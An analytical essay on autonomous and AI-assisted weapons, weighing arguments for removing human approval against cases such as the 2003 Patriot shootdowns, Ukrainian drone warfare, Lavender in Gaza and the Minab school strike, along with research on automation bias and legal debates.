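A missile flying at 1 km per second that appears on a ship's radar at 20 km will arrive in 20 seconds. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm the track, and the ship's interceptor flies as fast as the missile and must hit it at least 2 km away. The interceptor takes 2 seconds to fly that far, so it must launch by the time the missile is 4 km away, which is 16 seconds after detection. That leaves an officer 11 seconds to approve the launch, or about 1.4 seconds per missile if eight arrive together.

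The case for automatic fire has three premises:

1. A person cannot decide in time.
2. Waiting could cost the ship and its crew.
3. The software can tell an incoming missile from everything else in the sky.

The first is true of the eight missiles but doubtful for a single one, since a trained officer can do a lot in 11 seconds. The second is hard to dispute. The third usually holds on the open sea, where very little else flies straight at a warship at that speed, but it is much weaker near airports or among friendly aircraft.

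The argument from speed is much weaker for a drone that hunts infantry than for Phalanx. A soldier on foot covers about 1.5 metres in a second, and the attacker usually chooses when to strike. Even if a launcher will drive away in fifteen minutes, an operator has time to check the target again. People are also harder to classify. The law forbids attacking soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the Lieber Institute doubts that image recognition can reliably detect that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries.

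### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The third premise failed during the US-led invasion of Iraq, when Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. In a separate incident, a Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study, explains that the system misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

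The first error made the crew believe they were under attack. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew could not see the aircraft. Operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe device, which answers a coded radio signal, and the Tornado's had already failed. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) reports that the British inquiry also blamed the "wide classification criteria" in use. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had poor links to other radars that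 might have corrected them. Crews operated Patriot in a "largely automatic" way and were trained to trust the software.

That method was designed for heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. US units shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly 1 per 20,000 sorties. That error rate would be excellent in a laboratory, but the two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the US units' 11 engagements. As with launchers among ordinary trucks, real targets were so rare that even a low error rate made mistakes a large share of the engagements.

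The system's main purpose was missile defence, and none of the missiles it engaged caused any damage or deaths. A slower procedure might have let one of them through. The Board called the system's missile defence a substantial success. It asked for more operator involvement and control but did not propose abolishing automatic operation.

The shootdowns are the main real test of human supervision over an automatic weapon, and the supervisors did not prevent them. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, but the crews' training never included this information. The training consisted largely of routine drills, and inexperienced people often held key posts.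 Hawley also quotes a description of the unit culture as "trusting the system without question". He deliberately left out a step-by-step account of what the operators did, and the Board's full report is classified, so neither can be used to determine how much of each decision the crews made themselves.

A crew that expects one missile every three days could require approval for each shot and reserve the automatic mode for a mass attack. It would then sometimes fire too late at a real missile. The gain in safety would depend on whether the crew can tell when an icon is wrong in the few seconds available, and more authority alone would not teach them to do that.

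### Jamming

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. A pilot may therefore lose the link to the drone just before it hits. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Supporters of autonomy conclude that a drone should act alone when it loses its link, because otherwise it will fail.

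Reported success rates suggest that software helps a great deal. All of these come from CSIS:

| Drones | Reported success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap drones | 10–15% | Interviews with operators at the front |
| The same, flown by very skilled pilots | 30–50% | Interviews with operators at the front |
| Before autonomous navigation | 10–20% | The study's summary, which cites no trial |
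| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | The study's summary, which cites no trial |

The study also reports that a unit now often needs only one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. Eight or nine attempts per hit means a success rate of 11 to 13 per cent, which is consistent with the success rates in the study. But both claims may well come from the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the other. Elsewhere, the summary gives a three- to fourfold increase in the likelihood of success, whereas a rise from 15 to 75 per cent would be fivefold. "Success" is also a loose term, because operators expect the drone to hit a tank but not necessarily a vulnerable part of it.

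The improvement over very skilled pilots is closer to a doubling. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from supplying skill that most pilots lack, and the rest from overcoming jamming and delays in the video signal. Even a doubling would be valuable to an army short of pilots, and operators can learn to use these systems in half an hour to a day.

But these figures mainly concern drones that fly themselves to a target a person has chosen, so they support terminal guidance but don't show that software should choose targets. In combat, the software can recognise a target from about 1 km away on average. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover that distance in 50 seconds, so the pilot's decision would be less than a minute old at impact. The drone would be within a jammer's 300-metre range for only the last 15 seconds. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*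 (2026) reports that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish an attack this way after jamming cuts the link.

Many pilots now keep the link to their drones by steering them through a long fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. Such drones make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). A cable limits a drone's range and can snag, but the rapid spread of cables suggests that many units prefer a dependable link to a drone that acts alone.

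A drone can find a fixed target by following coordinates or stored pictures of the ground. If the targets are moving and beyond the reach of any reliable link, such as a column of trucks 60 km behind the front, the drone must choose for itself what to attack or achieve nothing. Armies can accept losing some cheap drones this way, but a commander who expects jamming along the whole front for weeks has a better argument for letting drones choose, at least in areas without civilians.

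### Numbers

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and a strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS. One person flies the drone, another monitors the sensors and checks for jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. No army has enough people to keep adding crews indefinitely, and Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia.

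The usual conclusion is that people must stop approving individual attacks. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts thought it inevitable that people would move into supervisory roles, especially once armies use drones in swarms. Simple arithmetic seems to support this conclusion. If 300 drones each needed a decision from the same officer every ten minutes, the officer would have two seconds for each decision.

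But approving targets takes less than half of the labour. Software that flies the drone and watches for jamming would free most of the crew and still leave the decision to attack with the commander. The number of decisions also depends on how many targets the drones find, and drones spend most of their time finding none. If those 300 drones find 60 targets in two hours, one officer has two minutes to decide on each, and two officers sharing the work have four.

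An officer can also approve a group of targets at once, such as twelve armoured vehicles in a field, and let the drones divide the vehicles among themselves. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a human selected the group. A Ukrainian attack in 2025 may have been similar. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* reports that three drones flew to a Russian position and decided together when to strike.

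The argument is stronger when many targets appear at once, which happens most often in air defence. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or 170 a day, and they tend to arrive in waves. The main difficulty is that there may be a hundred of them at once, rather than their speed, since a drone flying at 50 metres per second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 20 km. Ukraine has already destroyed dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems, according to a New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted as *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. The drones carry no crew, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone, provided no crewed aircraft are nearby.

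Some designers of these weapons have kept human approval. One developer is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step, "for now", according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

### Rivals

Robert Work, who approved Project Maven, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to a machine but might have to reconsider if authoritarian states did so. This argument holds only if an opponent is giving up human approval, its forces fight better as a result, and the gain is large enough for them to defeat an army that keeps human approval.

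There is reasonable evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous drones. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. CSIS names another Russian drone, the V2U, as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, but its paper is inconsistent on whether fully autonomous drones are in use. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, and later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Ukraine is experimenting too. According to Meduza, its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

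There is little evidence that drones fight better when they choose their own targets, and the best-documented drone to do so flew into a wall. The high success rates from Ukraine mostly reflect attacks on targets that pilots had picked. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. CSIS reported in 2025 that people still decided whether to engage.

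Libya is the closest thing to a test of whether forgoing weapons that attack without approval of each target loses wars. The UN panel called Turkey's advanced military technology a "decisive element" in Haftar's defeat in western Libya. But that technology included remotely piloted drones and powerful jammers, and artillery also supported the offensive. Haftar's forces lost to a better-equipped opponent, and nothing in the panel's account suggests that they would have won if a person had approved every strike against them.

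Supporters can reply that by the time the evidence arrives, it will be too late to catch up. This is a fair point and a good reason to run tests. CSIS itself proposes that the United States experiment with autonomy in its training exercises, where it can learn how such weapons behave without using them on anyone. The argument also works equally well for both sides. Russia can point to Ukraine's tests in Crimea and Ukraine to Zaporizhzhia, and each may then give up human approval because the other seems about to.

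### Escalation between opposing systems

In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons increase the risk of escalation, but offered no evidence. The concern is that two automatic systems, each following sensible rules, could start a battle that neither side's commanders wanted.

Suppose two navies, Blue and Red, patrol a disputed strait. Blue's ships automatically shoot down any drone that comes within 5 km. Red's drones automatically attack any ship that fires on them. If a Blue ship is attacked, the rest of the fleet automatically fires at every Red launcher in range. One day a Red drone with a navigation fault drifts to 4.9 km. Blue shoots it down, the other drones attack the ship, and Blue's fleet fires on Red's coast. This might take less than two minutes, and the captain could still be reading the first alert. If a person had to approve each attack,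 Red would probably have lost only one drone.

Rare mistakes also add up. If 50 pairs of opposing systems each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of starting such an exchange, the two navies could expect almost two a year.

The usual analogy is with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, automatic trading programs helped to drive US share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes, before most of the loss reversed. The analogy is useful because no single program had to malfunction badly for this to happen. A clash between two hostile navies could be harder to stop or reverse, because exchanges can halt trading and cancel bad trades, while no authority can halt both navies or bring back a sunken ship. But it could also unfold more slowly, because missiles take longer to arrive than share orders, and ships have a limited supply of them.

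A third incident from the Iraq invasion is perhaps the closest real example. A US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange went no further. The incident shows how easily a radar and an aircraft on the same side can look hostile to each other. But it is weak evidence about a chain reaction between machines, because a human pilot fired and both units were under a shared command that could sort out the mistake.

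The war in Ukraine also provides little evidence, because the two sides were already fighting at full scale before they tested these drones. Automatic guns have defended warships for about half a century without any known case of one starting a war, but they mostly shoot at incoming munitions and have seldom faced another automatic system. The fear of accidental escalation therefore rests mainly on reasoning and analogy, but the lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because there have been few situations in which it could have happened.

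Navies could reduce the risk without giving up their defences. The need for speed justifies shooting down an incoming missile automatically, but a counter-attack on whoever launched it can usually wait until the captain has read the alert.

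## How much human approval of a machine's recommendation adds

Requiring a person to approve a machine's recommendation improves safety only if what that person reads can change the decision. This is true of a captain who reads the alert before ordering a counter-attack and of an officer who approves targets recommended by software. If the officer would have approved a tanker as readily as a launcher, the approval added nothing, even though a human was in the loop. Reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that such approvals happen in war, though the evidence from both is incomplete. Experiments have had more encouraging results, but participants faced no enemy and had no commander waiting for an answer.

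### When an approval is a decision

An approval is a real decision if the officer has enough time, has information that didn't come from the machine, is competent to judge the recommendation, and is free to refuse it.

The time a person needs to review a recommendation depends on the kind of mistake they have to catch. Ten seconds may be enough to notice that the software has labelled a bus as a launcher, but it is far too short to find out who works in the warehouse next door.

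Independent information is harder to get. If the screen shows the truck with the long cylinder, a score of 0.83 and the cropped picture that the classifier used, the officer can catch a gross error but has no evidence beyond what the software had. Film from the other side of the truck or a report from a patrol would help. Some evidence only looks independent. An analyst's note, a language model's summary and an entry on a target list may all come from one old database record, and an officer who sees all three may feel sure without good reason.

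A competent officer knows when the software is unreliable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven made correct identifications about 60 per cent of the time overall but less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. An officer who knows only the overall rate will think an identification made in fog is about twice as likely to be correct as it is. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem, because nobody had trained them on errors found in earlier tests.

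An officer may have a formal right to refuse a recommendation but little freedom to use it. Approving might take one click, while refusing takes a written justification and a call to an impatient superior. The officer can also face more blame for a wrong refusal than for a wrong approval. An officer who refuses to strike a real launcher may have to answer for the missiles it fires, whereas the blame for striking a truck mistaken for a launcher will be spread over the software, its developers and everyone else who saw the alert.

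### What a review is worth

Outsiders can rarely inspect these conditions, but a headquarters can measure their effect by recording how often its reviewers reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

The detector in the earlier example produced 900 true alerts and 990 false ones, so 48 per cent were right. If a reviewer rejects a share *a* of the true alerts and a share *b* of the false ones, then

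share of approvals that are right = 900(1 − *a*) / [900(1 − *a*) + 990(1 − *b*)].

With invented rejection rates, the results look like this:

| Review | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Rejects 20% of all alerts at random | 720 | 792 | 48% |
| Hasty: rejects 20% of false alerts and 1% of true ones | 891 | 792 | 53% |
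| Careful: rejects 80% of false alerts and 5% of true ones | 855 | 198 | 81% |
| Two careful reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 812 | 40 | 95% |

The random reviewer rejects 378 alerts without improving anything. So when a military defends its procedure by saying that its officers refuse a fifth of all recommendations, it has not shown that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

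The careful reviewer approves 594 fewer wrong vehicles than the hasty one but lets 36 more launchers escape. Most people would accept that trade if the vehicles were full of civilians, but a commander whose own troops are within range of the launchers might hesitate. Even the careful reviewer approves 198 wrong vehicles, nearly one strike in five. Cutting the detector's false alarms to a tenth would do better without a reviewer, with about 90 per cent of strikes aimed at launchers, though human review can still add a lot to a good detector.

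The last row is optimistic. Two people who look at the same cropped picture will tend to make the same mistakes, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military used two recommendation systems in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Gospel searches surveillance data and recommends buildings and equipment as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender lists people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which published the testimony in April 2024 and shared it with the Guardian. The officers said Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

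The Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets, although the published figures conflict. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said it produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year. Another estimate for that war is 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, or about 18 a day. A US think tank's review of the war found that analysts had discarded their records of things they had examined and decided were not targets. The software therefore had plenty of examples of targets but few of anything else, and a classifier needs both to learn the difference. The think tank's vice president hoped Israel had since fixed this.

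One of the six officers, who checked dozens of targets a day, described spending "20 seconds for each target" and having "zero added-value as a human". Fifty checks of 20 seconds take less than 17 minutes, so the length of the working day can't explain why each one was so short. More probably, nobody asked for a longer check, or the officer had nothing else to look at. +972 reported that the main check was whether the target was a man. That would catch the error if Lavender had picked out a woman, but not if it had picked out a man who merely shared a fighter's name.

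The outlets also reported that the military checked a sample of Lavender's list, found it about 90 per cent accurate and then approved sweeping use. In the terms used for Maven, this is precision, the share of the people listed who belonged there. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 men were on the list by mistake. It is not publicly known how many of the listed men Israel attacked, so this figure can't be read as a count of deaths. It also excludes bystanders. Some of the officers said that the military preferred to strike low-ranking suspects at home, where a strike on a correctly identified man could also kill his family.

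The Israeli military rejects this account. It says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine every target. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) cite later Washington Post reporting and write that the early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted.

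These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because analysts may not have carried out the independent examination that the rules required, and six anonymous officers can't establish how common the short checks were. If commanders did set an acceptable confidence level, they made the most important human judgement then, once, for thousands of people. An analyst who later looked at one name was applying the commanders' decision about how much error to accept.

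Just Security, a law and policy journal, uses Lavender to illustrate the danger that operators will treat a machine's output as a human decision. Its account relies on the same reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation. The testimony is good evidence that human approval can add almost nothing, but weak evidence of how many of Israel's strikes were approved that way.

### The school in Minab

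At about 10.45 am on 28 February 2026, two cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The United States and Israel had begun attacking the country about an hour earlier.

Early counts of the dead varied. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March, while WRTV's headline was *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The Iranian authorities said 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), but their breakdown was inconsistent, listing 66 boys and 54 girls (120 in all) beside a total of "at least 110" schoolchildren. In September a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The city's prosecutor counted 156, according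 to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Since these later counts nearly agree, the true number is probably close to 157.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. A preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible. According to Shalev, Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded in May that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings or announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

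The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the UN mission rejected the idea that the United States hit the school by accident while attacking the military base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but press accounts differ on which crime. EconoTimes quotes an attack directed at a civilian object, while Anzalone quotes an indiscriminate attack.

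An old record most likely explains the choice of building. The school was once part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, before the authorities fenced it off and converted it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from US officials, cited in American press reports that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) summarised in *五角大楼调查人员*.

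Several later checks could have caught the mistake. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts. EconoTimes, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg connected to staff cuts. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards and that relying on outdated imagery was common.

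People have disagreed from the beginning about AI's part in the deadly strike on an Iranian school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that the compound was a preplanned target from a list Central Command had built up over decades. In Albergotti's account, reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since new walls and a separate entrance were visible from above and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

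The later Bloomberg report describes a larger role for software. According to that report, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven then included it among the sites recommended for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some of them had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to CCTV. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

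Both accounts can be right. People left a false entry in the database, and software may have copied it onto a list that looked freshly checked. This kind of error can happen without machine learning. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners relied on outdated maps and databases. Maven may have added a false sense that the missing check had taken place. To an officer who believes that the system flags old data, a screen without a warning looks like confirmation that the data is current, even if no check was made.

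"Recommended" could mean that an algorithm judged the site important, or only that Maven matched an existing entry to an available missile. The public doesn't know who approved the strike, how long they looked at it, or whether they saw a recent picture. Admiral Cooper has said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October, when the inquiry's findings were still unpublished, that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. If he is right, that doesn't justify the procedure, because the final human decision was the safeguard that was supposed to stop a missile from hitting a school.

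### A thousand targets in a day

The strike revived the worry that targeting has become too fast for people to check. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, the two organisations that could say how long officers spend on each target.

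Public figures allow only a rough estimate of the time available to approve each target, because the number of teams is secret. One team approving the first day's 1,000 targets in sequence over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each.

The calculation also assumes that the staff did all the work on the first day. Most of that day's targets were probably on a list before the war. If 900 of the 1,000 were, and the staff had properly checked them beforehand, 20 teams would have had nearly five hours for each of the other 100.

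But a check made years before a strike can go out of date, as the one at Minab did. If comparing a recent satellite picture with the record and searching for the address takes half an hour per target, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about three working days for a team of 20. The United States had spent months or years planning these strikes, and seven years had passed since the analyst's note, so haste on the morning of 28 February is a weak excuse for the failure.

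The problem of pace is more serious in a long campaign. Spending half an hour on each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days would take 6,500 hours. A cell of 20 would need about 40 working days to do this, working on nothing else, while the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell would need just over three hours each. Maven is attractive because it saves staff, but that saving also removes the people who could have checked the targets a second time.

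### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to make errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation, as when they approve a tanker as a target because the software labels it a launcher. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as when they assume that an old target record is sound because no warning appeared.

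Psychologists studied how people rely on automated aids in aviation long before armed forces had anything like Maven. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid monitored their instruments better. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, and sometimes followed its advice when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

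The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even though it is accurate enough to use. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Requiring a human decision would not have saved the aircraft, because the crew made the error.

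Two of those researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, ran one of the largest studies of how the two tendencies might appear in a military task. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures in which features were partly or fully hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

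After most of their first answers, participants received a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong. The researchers described its source as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch. In the control rounds, they learned that their team couldn't reach them and moved to the next picture without a suggestion or a chance to switch.

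The results, published in 2024, showed that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those with the most experience were better at judging when to follow it. Few participants scored high on knowledge of AI, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both quiz questions correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 they contacted, 236 finished it, for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

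| Easier pictures with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two percentages understate automation bias, because the total includes decisions for which the advice was right. The team estimated that the public followed wrong advice 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the source had been tested, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The young people in the public sample barely distinguished between the two.

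This is encouraging, since the cadets made less than half as many of the errors that critics of military AI fear most. Their training may be the reason, but West Point also selects its students, the cadets volunteered for the study, and they took it three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI. The cadets were also better at the task itself. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to chance. The adjustment for skill deals with some of this, but people weren't randomly assigned to training, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference in errors.

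Kahn and colleagues count the bottom row as algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias, which is doubtful. They say that they counted only the cases in which the AI's advice contradicted the first answer, yet the totals nearly equal the number of all easier pictures with AI advice. For the public, 702 people times five pictures times 45 per cent is about 1,580. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer was right and confirmed by the AI. They had no reason to switch, so keeping their answer isn't aversion. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

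A more basic obstacle to applying the result to an officer at a screen is that the participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. An officer using Maven typically sees the yellow box first, and may never form an opinion of their own to compare with it. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, which seem to have mattered at Minab.

Reviewers may become worse at catching errors as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate machine can still be safer overall. Suppose a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its reviewers catch half of the errors, so 2.5 per cent get through. If an improved system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and its bored reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors,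 0.9 per cent get through. Human approval then adds little, because it stops an error in only 0.1 per cent of cases, down from 2.5 per cent.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it themselves. Explanations are less dependable and can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

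Withholding the machine's answer at first can make people think. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary AI advice with designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants, who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, relied less on wrong advice with these designs, but still too much. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so officers allowed to choose their own interface may choose a worse one.

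For targeting, the officer would see the film without the software's box or score and record "launcher", "something else" or "can't tell" before seeing its answer. The officer would still know that only flagged vehicles reach the screen, so the test would not be fully blind. Mixing in one unflagged vehicle for every alert would fix that and occasionally reveal a launcher that the software had missed. It would also double the work, from 315 hours to 630 in the example of 1,890 alerts.

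Planting known errors is a second remedy. Airports have long inserted fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures to keep the screeners alert and measure how many they find. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that people who had experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though this didn't eliminate overreliance.

A targeting cell could do the same by feeding in a tanker labelled as a launcher, provided that a separate lock stops the false target from reaching a weapon. Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish the careful reviewer in the table from the hasty one. If an officer rejects 16 of the 20, the officer's true rejection rate is probably between 56 and 94 per cent. If an officer rejects only four, it is probably between 6 and 44 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because officers who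 are good at spotting mislabelled buses might still approve a strike on a former warehouse that became a clinic two years ago.

The third remedy is to limit the pace of approvals, with a minimum time for each or a maximum number per shift. The 2021 experiment included a mild version of this, a design that made people wait for advice. At ten minutes per alert, 20 officers can review at most 960 in an eight-hour shift. If the software produces 1,890, the commander has to find more reviewers, accept a backlog or raise the threshold for an alert. Without the limit, the officers would probably review each alert less carefully to keep up, and the commander might never notice. The limit is useless against missiles that arrive in 20 seconds, and an officer can let the ten minutes pass without examining the alert.

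No public trial seems to have tested any of these remedies on officers choosing real targets, and none of them would necessarily have saved the school in Minab, where reviewers reportedly had a day or two and the information was in the wrong system. For targets planned in advance, a simpler measure may help more. The database could lock any entry that nobody has compared with a recent picture in the past 90 days, so that planners can't assign a weapon to it. Staff could ignore the warnings that CNN's sources described. A senior officer could still override a lock, but only under their own name and one site at a time.

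## Legal and moral arguments about leaving the decision to a machine

Locks, planted errors and slower approvals can make human checks work better, but they are not reasons to require a human check. If software picked targets more accurately than officers, the practical case for human approval would largely disappear. Lawyers and philosophers have argued that a person should decide anyway, because of the law of war, the need for someone to answer for each death, or the dignity of the people killed. The arguments from law and responsibility are good reasons to restrict autonomous weapons, but commanders can address many of these concerns by limiting how they use the weapons. Only the dignity argument would clearly still apply to a weapon that never made a mistake, and it is hard to reconcile with how armies already fight.

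### The argument from law

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded a group that campaigns for arms control of robots, believes that existing law already requires human judgement. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues roughly as follows:

1. An attack is lawful only if someone has judged, in its particular context, that the target is lawful and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive.
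2. A machine cannot make those judgements.
3. A human must therefore make them for every attack.

Asaro shows how much judgement distinction can require by using the rule that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. ICRC guidance sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or to injure protected people. The act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, must cause that harm in a single causal step. The person must also be acting to help one side against the other.

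A drone might film a man with a rifle digging beside a road at night. He could be burying a bomb, or he could be mending a water pipe and carrying the rifle only to protect himself from robbers. The film shows the digging and the rifle, but the tests also depend on what he is trying to do.

Proportionality is even harder to judge. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report that lawyers explain the rule with notions such as "common sense" and "good faith". He added that the value of a target constantly changes. Destroying a bridge, for example, may be worth far less once the enemy column that needed it has crossed.

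The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building the law into the weapon. As Asaro describes it, programmers would translate the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints. A component called an "ethical governor" would check each proposed action against these constraints and block any that violated them. On this view, the machine only has to do better than the soldiers who would otherwise decide, and soldiers make mistakes and commit crimes.

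A robot has some advantages in that comparison. It feels no panic or desire for revenge, and an army can risk losing it. A frightened soldier may immediately shoot the driver of a car that fails to slow down at a checkpoint. A robot could wait and fire only if someone fires at it first. The United Nations report mentions this ability to "shoot second" and a legal argument that armies might have a duty to use robots if they followed the law better than people.

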